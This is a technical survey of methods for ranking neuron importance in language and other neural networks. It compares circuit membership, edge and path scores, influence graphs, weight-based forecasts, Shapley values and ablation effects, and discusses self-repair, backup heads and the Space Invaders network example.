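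Membership in a circuit is also unstable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to produce D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, added a control condition, and ran ACDC three times per condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Repeated runs in the same condition produced different circuits that worked interchangeably. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared across most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Many of the other edges are therefore in a particular circuit largely by chance, and their membership is little evidence of their importance. This result is for heads and MLP blocks, and it could be weaker or stronger for neurons.

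Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only edges that most runs select. The share of runs that select an edge could also be used as its score. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly extract a circuit from every ten prompts and score each path by the share of circuits that contain it. If ACDC took edges in random order, each of two interchangeable neurons would be selected half the time, which matches the equal split of their Shapley values. But selection frequency measures how reliably an effect exceeds the threshold τ, not how large it is. A neuron whose effect is always slightly above τ gets the same score as one that produces the whole behaviour.

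A neuron can be in the circuit through only some of its edges, but ablating it cuts all of them. Giving the whole neuron a 1 can therefore credit it with edges that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits that kept every outgoing edge of each selected node were up to 85 percentage points more accurate than circuits that kept only the selected edges.

### Adding up edge scores

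If the search has already scored the edges, it seems wasteful to throw the scores away. An obvious alternative is to add up the scores of a neuron's outgoing edges. For EAP scores, however, the edges then drop out of the calculation. The residual stream adds u's output to the input of every later node, so the gradient for u's output is the sum of the gradients for those inputs:

Σᵥ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂xᵥ = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂zᵤ

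The right-hand side is u's attribution-patching score. With EAP-IG, the sum is the variant of integrated gradients that averages the gradient as the input moves and then multiplies that average by the total change in activation. In both cases, adding up all the signed edge scores gives a number that can be computed without a circuit.

Summing the absolute values of a neuron's outgoing edge scores gives a different result from summing the signed scores. A neuron with outgoing scores of +5 and −4 has a signed sum of 1 and an absolute sum of 9. The absolute sum measures how much passes through the neuron, but ablating the neuron would change the metric by only about 1. Summing only the edges that survived pruning gives a third result, which depends on the pruning cut-off.

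Edges contain useful information. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) reports benchmark results for the object-recipient task. On a measure of retained performance, circuits selected by edge scores reached 1.82 in GPT-2 small and 1.63 in Qwen-2.5, compared with 0.76 and 0.29 for circuits selected by a comparable node score. On a multiple-choice task, the two methods tied at 0.77.

An edge score doesn't isolate one edge's contribution, though. Patching the edge from one MLP block to the next changes the second block's output, and this change reaches the model's output by every available route. Brunello and colleagues score complete paths instead. They remove the source's contribution from the next node's input, recompute that node's output, and pass only the resulting change to the following node, repeating this along the path until they reach the logits. Their search starts at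 the model's output and extends a path only while its effect exceeds a threshold. Each edge's score is then the sum of the scores of the paths that use it.

The circuits this method found for the object-recipient task in GPT-2 small contained 97.5% of the nodes and 47.6% of the edges in the known circuit. On the benchmark, the method scored 2.24 in GPT-2 small but only 0.35 in Qwen-2.5, perhaps because the search covered too few paths in the deeper model.

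Path scores can be added up for a neuron too, since every path through it leaves by exactly one edge. The total is correct if everything downstream is linear, but MLPs are not. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, x − 1) outputs 0 if it receives 1 from either of two paths alone, but 1 if it receives 1 from both. Chen and colleagues account for this difference by writing an MLP's output as the sum of its outputs for each part of the input separately, plus a "compensation" term. They build their paths from the separate outputs, so the path scores leave out any effect that inputs have only in combination.

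### Influence over all paths

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a rule that uses the whole graph. They first replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features. For each prompt, they then froze the attention patterns and normalisation factors, so that each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The value of an edge from node s to node t is s's activation times the weight connecting them. Their nodes are features, but they note that the same steps work with raw neurons.

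The influence score of a node takes four steps to compute:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the weights entering each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. The entry A[t, s] is now the share of t's input that comes from s.
3. Add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes, where a path's strength is the product of its shares. This is B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I. The series ends because the graph has no loops.
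4. Take the rows of B that belong to output words and average them, weighted by the probability the model gives each word.

For a small example, suppose neuron u feeds neuron w, w contributes 10 to the output, and a parallel neuron p contributes 8. There is only one output word, and w has no input other than u. The shares are then

A[w, u] = 1, A[output, w] = 10/18 = 0.556, A[output, p] = 8/18 = 0.444

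and all other entries are zero. The only two-edge path runs from u through w to the output and has a strength of 1 × 0.556. The row of B for the output therefore gives u and w an influence of 0.556 each, and p an influence of 0.444.

The scores add up to 1.556 because the path through u and w counts in full toward both of their scores. Shapley values split that credit instead, which changes the ranking, as the next section shows. The scores also have no units. If w contributed 1,000 and p contributed 800, their influence would be the same as before, so these scores can rank neurons on one prompt but can't compare a neuron's importance across prompts.

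Absolute values don't distinguish inhibition from excitation. If p contributes −8 instead of 8, its influence is still 0.444, even though the output is now 2 and ablating p raises it to 10. A neuron can also have a large influence and no net effect. If u reaches the output through one neuron that adds 5 and another that subtracts 5, its influence is 1, but ablating it changes nothing. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative. This would give p an influence of 0 and w an influence of 1, which still doesn't show that p lowers the output. Keeping the signs would make the shares erratic, since inputs of 10 and −9 add up to 1 and would get shares of 10 and −9.

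The graph omits causes that act by changing where a head attends, because attention patterns are frozen, as in RelP. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not that the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" directed attention there. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B. It misses the effect of features that mark the correct answer, because they act through attention, although interventions showed that these features are crucial.

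The graph also contains only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the question is about something familiar. Their inactivity helps explain why the model answers, but inactive features have no edges in the graph. The problem is milder with raw neurons. A neuron with an activation near zero has weak edges, even if its activation is that low only because another neuron suppresses it. Ameisen and colleagues work around this by comparing two prompts and including features that are active on either.

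Graphs of features are also incomplete because the transcoder reproduces the MLPs imperfectly. To account for this, they include error nodes, which feed later nodes but have no inputs of their own. On one obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes at the obfuscated words were error nodes, so the circuit could not be traced back any further from them. Neuron graphs don't have this gap, although they are harder to read.

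### Forecasts from weights and from roles

Unlike all the rules so far, a weight-based forecast doesn't need the model's activations on the prompts in question. The dot product of a neuron's column of W₂ with the difference between the output vectors for "are" and "is" predicts, up to a normalisation factor, how much each unit of activation shifts the logit difference by the direct route. In the same way, the dot product of that column with a later neuron's input weights predicts how strongly the first neuron drives the second. The sign of the result can distinguish neurons that promote the correct verb from neurons that oppose it.

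Ameisen and colleagues calculated such "virtual weights" between transcoder features and found interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost any two have some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. They sampled 1,000 features from an 18-layer model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. Some of these pairs may have been active together on rarer text, but using such weights to make predictions would mostly predict effects that don't occur.

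One remedy is to weight each connection by how often its two ends are active together. If V is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, the corrected weight is

V · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where E is the average over a large body of text. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this moved many more sensible connections to the top of the list. But some extremely small weights became strong ones, so the activation statistics were doing much of the work. The correction also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active with it. Restricting the analysis to one task worked better. Among features that were active on addition problems, most of the connections made sense.

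Virtual weights also leave out everything that travels through attention. This is a serious omission for subject-verb agreement, since in pythia-1b an attention head carries the number information from the subject to the verb. Weights alone don't determine how active a neuron will be on a given set of prompts, so they predict its effect per unit of activation and not its importance. Ameisen and colleagues used the weights to describe how features are connected and didn't compare them with importance scores for neurons.

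A role-based forecast begins with an analyst's description of what a neuron does. If the ten subject neurons in pythia-1b detect plurals and are close to zero on singular nouns, setting them to zero should hurt performance on sentences with plural subjects and leave it nearly unchanged on singular ones. Mean ablation should hurt performance on both, because a singular subject would then carry some of the plural signal. Such forecasts specify the direction of an effect and which prompts it should appear on, but seldom its size.

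These predictions also depend on identifying each feature's role correctly. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features represents a number ending in 6 and another a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues set the features for 6 to the negative of their normal value, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the assigned roles if the model was now adding 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

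A feature's role is unusually easy to check in addition, because researchers can test every feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues relied on examples of text at first and labelled a feature "sums ending in 5" when its role was "6 plus 9". The mistaken label implies that the feature matters for 7 plus 8, while the correct one implies that it doesn't. Labels can also be too broad. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so a label such as "says 'during'" would predict that a feature matters on prompts where it is inactive.

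A label based only on what activates a neuron may also describe information that the network represents but doesn't use. To avoid this, *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding features from the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which a component's outputs change with its inputs. The Jacobian reflects what a component does with its input, but it also depends on that input, so the method doesn't make predictions from the weights alone.

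### The circularity problem

Agreement between a circuit and an importance score proves little if attribution scores determined which neurons are in the circuit, as in Arora and colleagues' work. This problem is common. EAP-IG selects edges by attribution score, and Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs by influence, keeping the nodes that account for roughly 80% of it. Testing on new prompts shows that the selection wasn't a fluke of the original prompts, but it doesn't show that the graph contributed anything. To show that, the circuit has to predict importance better than the scores used to select it.

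ACDC doesn't use gradients but has a related problem. It keeps an edge because removing it changed the output, so the method itself partly guarantees agreement with single-ablation effects. Confirming a graph by intervention can also be circular. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is frozen, suppressing a feature is almost certain to change the features it feeds directly, because the edge was calculated from the same weights. Only effects further downstream really test the graph.

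Influence scores are more similar to attribution scores than their definition suggests. If the signs were kept and the normalisation skipped, the sum over all paths from a node to an output would equal the node's activation times the gradient in the linearised model. RelP computes the same kind of score for neurons without building a graph. Influence scores also use absolute values and normalisation, which cause some of their errors.

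The table ranks the rules from most to least independent of attribution scores.

| Rule | What it shares with attribution scores |
|---|---|
| Forecast from weights | The effect per unit of activation, for the direct route to the output |
| Forecast from a role | Often the choice of which neurons to label |
| Influence over all paths | The activations and the linearised weights, but not the signs or the scale |
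| Membership | Everything, if the circuit is a top-k selection; no gradients, if ACDC found it |
| Signed sum of all outgoing edge scores | Everything, since the sum is the neuron's own attribution score |

If gradient-based scores were the only concern, membership in an ACDC circuit would rank as more independent than influence. A weight-based forecast is the most independent, but only as long as it ignores the prompts. A neuron in the last layer can reach the output only directly, so multiplying its forecast by the change in its activation between two prompts gives almost exactly its attribution score.

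## When the two rankings must agree and when they cannot

A circuit can describe a network correctly and still rank its neurons in the wrong order, because different importance scores can rank the same neurons differently. When every neuron adds a fixed amount to the metric, all the scores produce the same ranking. The rankings can differ when one neuron can replace another, two neurons have an effect only together, or one neuron cancels another's effect.

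### When contributions add up

Suppose neuron i raises the metric by a fixed amount wᵢ, whichever other neurons are intact:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ wᵢ, summed over the neurons i in S

Ablating neuron i in the intact network then lowers the metric by wᵢ. The restoration effect, v({i}) − v(∅), is the increase in the metric when neuron i alone is restored in a fully ablated network, and it also equals wᵢ. The Shapley value is wᵢ as well, because it averages marginal contributions that all equal wᵢ. A circuit that predicts one of these three scores therefore predicts the other two.

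Even when neurons interact, the scores can agree on much of the ranking. Suppose neurons interact only in pairs. Let wᵢ now stand for neuron i's restoration effect, and let sᵢ be the sum of its interactions with all the others. The Shapley value is then wᵢ + sᵢ/2, and the single-ablation effect is wᵢ + sᵢ. Because the Shapley value is halfway between the other two scores, a neuron that ranks above another on both of them also ranks above it on Shapley value. Neurons whose effects are much larger than their interactions stay at the top of every list, while neurons with similar effects easily change places. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) presents a multi-perturbation method that estimates interactions as well as contributions.

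### A game with six neurons

In this example, a metric is 0 when six neurons, A to F, are all ablated. Neuron A adds 4. Either B or C adds 6, and having both adds no more than having one. D and E add 6 together but nothing separately. F subtracts 2. The intact network therefore scores 4 + 6 + 6 − 2 = 14.

| Neuron | Single-ablation effect | Restoration effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
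| B | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| F | −2 | −2 | −2 |

B and C are redundant, so ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both causes a drop of 6. D and E are both needed, so restoring only one of them has no effect. F causes no disagreement between the rankings because it subtracts the same amount in every setting.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0.52 between the Shapley values and either of the other scores. It is −0.09 between single ablation and restoration, so a circuit that predicted one of these two rankings perfectly would be almost no use for predicting the other.

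All three columns add up to 14, but for the two ablation scores this is a coincidence. The single-ablation effects count the 6 from D and E twice and the 6 from B and C not at all, and the two errors cancel. So checking that the effects add up to the total does not test whether contributions are additive.

Suppose a search goes through the neurons one at a time and removes each one whose removal doesn't lower the metric. It removes F and whichever of B and C it reaches first. If that is B, the remaining circuit is A, C, D and E, which scores 16, for a faithfulness of 16/14, or 1.14. But the neurons outside it, B and F, still score 4 on their own, so its completeness is 4/14, or 0.29. Membership in this circuit has a rank correlation of 0.75 with single ablation, 0.61 with the Shapley values and 0.11 with restoration. A method that measured all six single-ablation effects before removing every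 neuron whose effect was at or below zero would lose both B and C, and faithfulness would fall to 10/14, or 0.71.

A drawing of this network would show B and C feeding one node and D and E feeding another. Unless the circuit also specifies how each node combines its inputs, the two pairs look identical. A rule based only on the connections and the size of each node's output would give all four neurons the same score, which matches their Shapley values but not their scores under either kind of ablation.

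Interactions can even reverse the sign of a score. Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that help if both are present or both are absent, but do harm if only one is present. For example, the metric could be 0 with neither neuron, −3 with only one and 2 with both. Each neuron then has a single-ablation effect of 5, a restoration effect of −3 and a Shapley value of 1.

### One function that contains all three scores

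In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen showed how to extend v from subsets to everything in between. Let xᵢ be the probability that neuron i is intact, independently of the others. The multilinear extension is the expected value of the metric:

g(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ v(S) · Π xᵢ · Π (1 − xⱼ)

The sum runs over all subsets S, the first product over the neurons i in S, and the second over the neurons j outside it. For the six-neuron game, with a to f as the probabilities for neurons A to F, this becomes

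g = 4a + 6(b + c − bc) + 6de − 2f

The slope of g with respect to b is 6(1 − c). When every neuron is intact, c is 1 and the slope is 0, which is B's single-ablation effect. When every neuron is ablated, the slope is 6, which is B's restoration effect. Along the diagonal, where every probability equals t, the slope is 6(1 − t). Its average as t goes from 0 to 1 is 3, which is B's Shapley value. For D, the slope along the diagonal is 6t, which rises from 0 to 6 and also averages 3.

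The same holds for every metric. To see why the diagonal gives the Shapley value, let each neuron arrive at a random time between 0 and 1. At time t, each other neuron has arrived with probability t, so the slope at t is the expected marginal contribution of a neuron that arrives then. Random arrival times produce every order equally often, so averaging the slope over t is the same as averaging the marginal contribution over orders.

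The extension also shows how the scores behave for larger groups. If three neurons add 6 only when all three are intact, each one's slope along the diagonal is 6t². Each has a single-ablation effect of 6, a restoration effect of 0 and a Shapley value of 2. Averaging the single-ablation and restoration effects no longer gives the Shapley value, because the average is 3, which is too high by half.

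B, C, D and E have equal Shapley values only because the rest of the network doesn't affect what they contribute. The image classifier that Ghorbani and Zou studied hardly worked once about a tenth of its filters were missing. If the two pairs are part of a large network like that and count only while at least nine tenths of it is intact, C is nearly always present in that range, so B seldom makes a difference. Averaging 6(1 − t), with everything below t = 0.9 set to zero, gives B a Shapley value of 0.03. The same calculation gives D 0.57, 19 times as much. In a fragile network, Shapley values are also higher for jointly necessary neurons than for redundant ones, so their ranking moves towards the single-ablation ranking.

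Real activations need not follow the multilinear extension, because halving an activation is different from ablating the neuron half the time. Suppose the metric is max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1), and the activations are 1 and 2. The metric is 0 with only the first neuron, 1 with only the second and 2 with both, so the Shapley values are 0.5 and 1.5. Integrated gradients gives 0.67 and 1.33 if it raises both activations from zero together. The scores differ because Shapley values average over networks in which each neuron is fully on or off, while integrated gradients averages over networks in which both are partly on. The two methods agree when the metric is multilinear in the activations, as in the earlier example of a₁·a₂.

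Gradients at a single point, as in attribution patching, are even further from the extension. With the other neurons held fixed, the extension changes linearly as one neuron goes from ablated to intact, whereas the metric's actual response to that neuron's activation can be nonlinear.

### A reversal caused by depth

Rankings can also differ without any redundancy or inhibition. In the small graph used earlier to explain influence scores, neuron u feeds neuron w, w contributes 10 to the output, and a parallel neuron p contributes 8. Ablating either u or w lowers the output by 10, and ablating p lowers it by 8. But u is the only input to w, so neither adds anything without the other, and the Shapley value splits the 10 evenly between them. Each gets 5 and p gets 8, so p moves from last place to first.

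Like single ablation, the influence scores rank u and w above p. The circuit is completely correct and every step in it is linear, yet it ranks the neurons in a different order from their Shapley values. Longer chains make this mismatch worse. If k neurons in a row are needed to produce the 10, each has a Shapley value of 10/k, so a neuron's value can be low only because its route to the output is long.

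The reversal also depends on which neurons are scored. If only w and p are in the game and u always stays intact, w has a Shapley value of 10 and ranks above p again. Single-ablation effects don't depend on this choice. A comparison between a circuit and Shapley values therefore has to specify which neurons are in the game, because adding upstream neurons can change how the existing ones rank.

### Erasure and backup

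Ablating an important neuron on its own can have little effect because downstream parts of the model change their output when the neuron is gone. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In erasure, a downstream part normally cancels some of the neuron's contribution, and stops when there is nothing to cancel. In self-repair, another part supplies the contribution only when the original is missing.

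Suppose neuron P adds 10. In the erasure case, neuron N removes 7 of that 10. In the backup case, neuron Q adds 7, but only if P is ablated.

| Neuron | Single-ablation effect | Restoration effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, with N erasing | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| N | −7 | 0 | −3.5 |
| P, with Q as backup | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Q | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

P's three scores are the same in both cases, so measuring P alone can't distinguish erasure from backup, but measuring the other neuron can. In the intact network, ablating N raises the metric by 7, while ablating Q has no effect. A circuit derived from the intact network could therefore include N, with a negative sign, but would probably leave out Q.

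### Backup heads

The best-known case of backup is in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy that name to the output. Backup name movers normally don't copy it, but they start to when the name movers are ablated. Negative name movers lower the correct name's score, and the researchers speculated that this limits the model's loss when its prediction is wrong.

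Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the logit of the correct name exceeds that of the competing name by 2.57. Ablating the three main name movers reduces this margin by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so the single-ablation effects understate what these heads do as a group.

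Their method scores each head by how much its ablation effect grows after the name movers are removed. They prove that this change is the sum of all the interactions between the head and the removed set. They also prove that, in the intact model, a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, just as Q matches a neuron that does nothing.

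To test the method, they ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked how often one of the eight backups outranked a head that wasn't a backup. Single ablation scored 0.603, the best attribution method applied to the intact model scored 0.665, and the growth score reached 0.941, where chance is 0.5. The growth score fell to 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general. When they removed the name movers but held the known backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups carry part of the behaviour.

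Earlier researchers identified these backups by a similar test, which makes the high score less surprising. A measure closer to the original one, based on the change in each head's direct effect on the two names, scored even higher, at 0.971. Results were weaker elsewhere. On 12 new test cases covering four kinds of head, the growth score agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. In all eight of the other models, the heads it selected completed circuits better than random heads, but they outperformed the next most active heads of the same type in only five.

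### Repair across layers and on ordinary text

Backup also occurs in a larger model on a different task. McGrath and colleagues ablated each attention layer and MLP layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking what sport a player was known for. They replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the logit of the model's top answer, with the total effect of the ablation, which includes every change downstream.

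In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. It should normally be at least as large, since an ablation can also damage later layers that use the missing output. For the middle layers, downstream changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between direct effect and downstream compensation explained 92% of the variance. In earlier layers, more of the compensation came from other attention layers. By layer 23, almost all of it came from MLPs that normally suppress the top answer (erasure) and did so less after the ablation. The model was trained without dropout, which some researchers had suspected of causing such compensation.

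Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the regularity disappears at a finer scale. They ablated single attention heads in several models on general text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. It was sometimes close to zero and sometimes larger than the head's contribution, in which case ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

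Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that is left. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation increases the amplification by 2%. Removing the head's contribution leaves 9.5, which the extra amplification raises to 9.69, so the net loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough. This compensation involves no backup neuron. Normalisation makes every neuron that writes to the stream interact a little with every other one, and a circuit with frozen normalisation factors leaves those interactions out.

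Individual neurons also contribute to the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, researchers looked at the tokens where one head mattered most. On more than 40% of them, at least one last-layer neuron by itself compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Most such neurons had been opposing the head and opposed it less after the ablation. But the neurons varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Averaging over many prompts could therefore give each of these neurons a low importance score even if it matters a great deal on a few of them.

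Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit discovery can still work despite imperfect repair, because it only has to decide whether a component matters. A few components matter far more than the rest, and most of these few would still pass the threshold if repair masked half of their effect. That argument is reasonable for deciding which components belong in the circuit, but it doesn't extend to ranking them. If repair masks 70% of one neuron's effect and none of another's, the two can easily swap places in the ranking while both stay in the circuit.

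### AND, OR and additive gates in circuits

The studies of self-repair look for interactions around a removed part. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies the connections of whole circuits in GPT-2 small. In an AND gate, a node responds only if all its inputs are present, as with D and E in the six-neuron game. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, as with B and C. In an additive (ADDER) gate, each input has a separate effect.

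Simple networks can implement AND, OR and addition. If x is the sum of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, then max(0, x − 1) computes AND, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) computes OR, and max(0, x) computes the sum.

They classified edges by running each search in two directions. Noising starts from the normal prompt and corrupts one edge at a time, like single ablation. Denoising starts from a corrupted prompt and restores one edge at a time, like the restoration effect. Edges that only noising finds count as AND, edges that only denoising finds count as OR, and edges that both find count as additive. Noising is the usual choice, so most published methods miss all or part of each OR gate. A search that removes edges one by one keeps only one of the gate's inputs, and EAP, which scores every edge while the others are intact, finds none.

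They checked the labels by removing one or two edges into the same node, with 30 repetitions per node. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive edges did clearly more damage than removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage. That last result follows almost automatically from how the method labels OR edges, but the comparison between one and two AND edges does test whether the labels are right.

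The measured frequency of each gate depends on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive edges, while EAP and a method that learns which edges to mask found far fewer OR edges. In every case, the additive gates contributed most to the output, and AND and OR gates contributed less and about equally. Since importance scores agree wherever contributions add, this is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict one score from another.

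If one search keeps more edges than the other, additive edges get the wrong label. The damage measure was KL divergence, which roughly quadruples when a small shift in the logits doubles, so two edges can have additive effects on the logits and still seem to interact. The three gates also leave out erasure, where one input cancels another. The nodes were attention heads and MLP blocks, so the results provide little evidence about how the neurons inside one block combine.

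The pattern of connections may matter more than the counts. On the object-recipient task, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several heads that detect a repeated name, while AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. If neurons behave similarly, then when a circuit labels two neurons with the same role, there is reason to expect that ablating either one alone will understate its importance. Intact-state attribution scores don't indicate this, so a circuit could predict something that the scores used to build it do not.

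### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like repair after an ablation is a relationship that was already present, although words like "repair" and "backup" suggest that the network changes its behaviour. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true. The statements came in pairs that differed in only one detail. In every model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer.

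They then moved these core neurons in steps from their normal activation to their activation on the opposite statement. Write λ for the strength of the signal that remains, so that 1 is the normal model, 0 has no information about the answer, and −1 has the opposite information. At each step they measured the contribution of other units by giving each unit the value it would have on the opposite statement in an equally altered model. The contribution of a downstream unit was close to a straight line:

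E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the part of a unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ captures the part that does. Units with a positive γ pass on the core signal and are called relays, while those with a negative γ oppose it and are called counterweights. The team tested 81 downstream units, which included MLP neurons and directions in the outputs of heads and MLPs. γ was clearly different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two values in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model.

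In this picture, N from the erasure example is a counterweight whose own contribution is zero. A dormant backup such as Q can fit the same equation. A unit with an own contribution of 7 and a γ of −7 contributes nothing in the normal model and 7 when the core signal is gone. Backup and erasure could then be the same mechanism with different constants. In GPT-2 small's object-recipient circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

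The law also explains why measured compensation depends on the replacement value. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The neutral value is 2, and swapping in the value for the false statement corresponds to λ = −1. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −2, which pushes harder towards "false" than the false statement does. Zero ablation would therefore release more of the counterweights than mean ablation, and the two methods would give different measurements of repair for the same neuron.

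These numbers don't measure how common counterweights are in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity, and studied one task at one position in the prompt. The response was linear only between the normal activation and its opposite, and levelled off beyond that. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Both figures can be right, because deleting a whole head shrinks the residual stream much more than moving one neuron to another natural value does.

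The most useful predictor of a unit's importance is how closely its input weights align with the output direction of the core neurons, which can be measured without running the model on any prompt. Within each model, this alignment had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of γ, and of 0.68 to 0.86 with the size of the unit's effect in the normal model, measured by swapping in its value from the opposite statement. A single connection read from the weights therefore predicted both a unit's interaction with the core and much of its individual importance. Because the alignment doesn't indicate whether a unit is a relay or a counterweight, it can predict the size of an effect but not whether ablating the unit helps or hurts.

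## Evidence from small networks and networks with known circuits

A language model has too many neurons to ablate in every combination, and nobody knows its true circuits in advance. In a network of a few dozen neurons, researchers can sample combinations of ablations thoroughly and compare the results with the complete wiring. Other researchers build transformers to implement an algorithm they already know, which gives them a correct circuit to compare with.

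### A 19-neuron player of Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. They used a genetic algorithm to evolve its connections and weights, and the resulting network has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve input neurons, numbered −1 to −12, receive a compressed version of two game frames, and six output neurons stand for the six possible actions. The network plays weakly, scoring 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

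The study ablated each neuron and connection individually, then estimated Shapley values for both from 1,000 random orders. Single ablations identified inputs −1 and −9 as essential, while most other neurons seemed to make little difference. Neuron 0 ranked first by Shapley value, although ablating it alone had almost no effect. Input −4 had a clearly negative Shapley value, which the single ablations did not reveal.

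Cutting the loop from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. But ablating neuron 0 entirely, which removes the loop and the neuron's ten other connections, did no harm.

Fakhar and Hilgetag traced this result to the network's wiring. Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Input −4 excites it, but the loop inhibits it, so the intact network usually chooses the action of neuron 4, which it selects often, over that of neuron 0. Without the loop, the network chooses "do nothing" and the player freezes. Cutting the input from −4 as well restores normal play. Neuroscientists call this a Sprague effect, after cases in which a second brain lesion reverses the damage done by a first.

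The mechanism can be written as a game with two players, the loop and the input from −4. Let the metric be 0 if the input is present without the loop, and 1 otherwise.

| Connection | Single-ablation effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Loop from neuron 0 to itself | 1 | 0.5 |
| Input from −4 to neuron 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

This matches the measurements, in which both methods ranked the loop as the most important connection and only the Shapley values showed that the input from −4 is harmful. But ablating neuron 0 removes both connections at once, and in this small game that changes nothing in any setting. The mechanism therefore explains the ranking of the connections but not why neuron 0 has the highest Shapley value of any neuron. Something else about how neuron 0 interacts with the other neurons must contribute.

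The researchers used importance scores to decide where to look and then traced the circuit, whereas this report asks whether a circuit can predict which neurons matter. The Sprague effect might have been predictable from the signed weights, but someone who traced only what drives the chosen actions in normal play could easily have left out neuron 0.

Fakhar and Hilgetag recorded how much each single ablation changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. These changes were larger for neurons and connections whose ablation lowered the score more, but they had no relationship with the Shapley values. The correlation changes and the score drops agreed at least partly because both came from the same ablations, so their agreement was weak evidence that either measure was right.

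They also describe an earlier experiment in which Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games would still start. Some transistors appeared to be needed for only one game. Jonas and Kording called the results "grossly misleading", because transistors perform simple operations that aren't specific to any game. The measured effects were real but a poor guide to what the transistors do.

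### Wiring and influence in echo state networks

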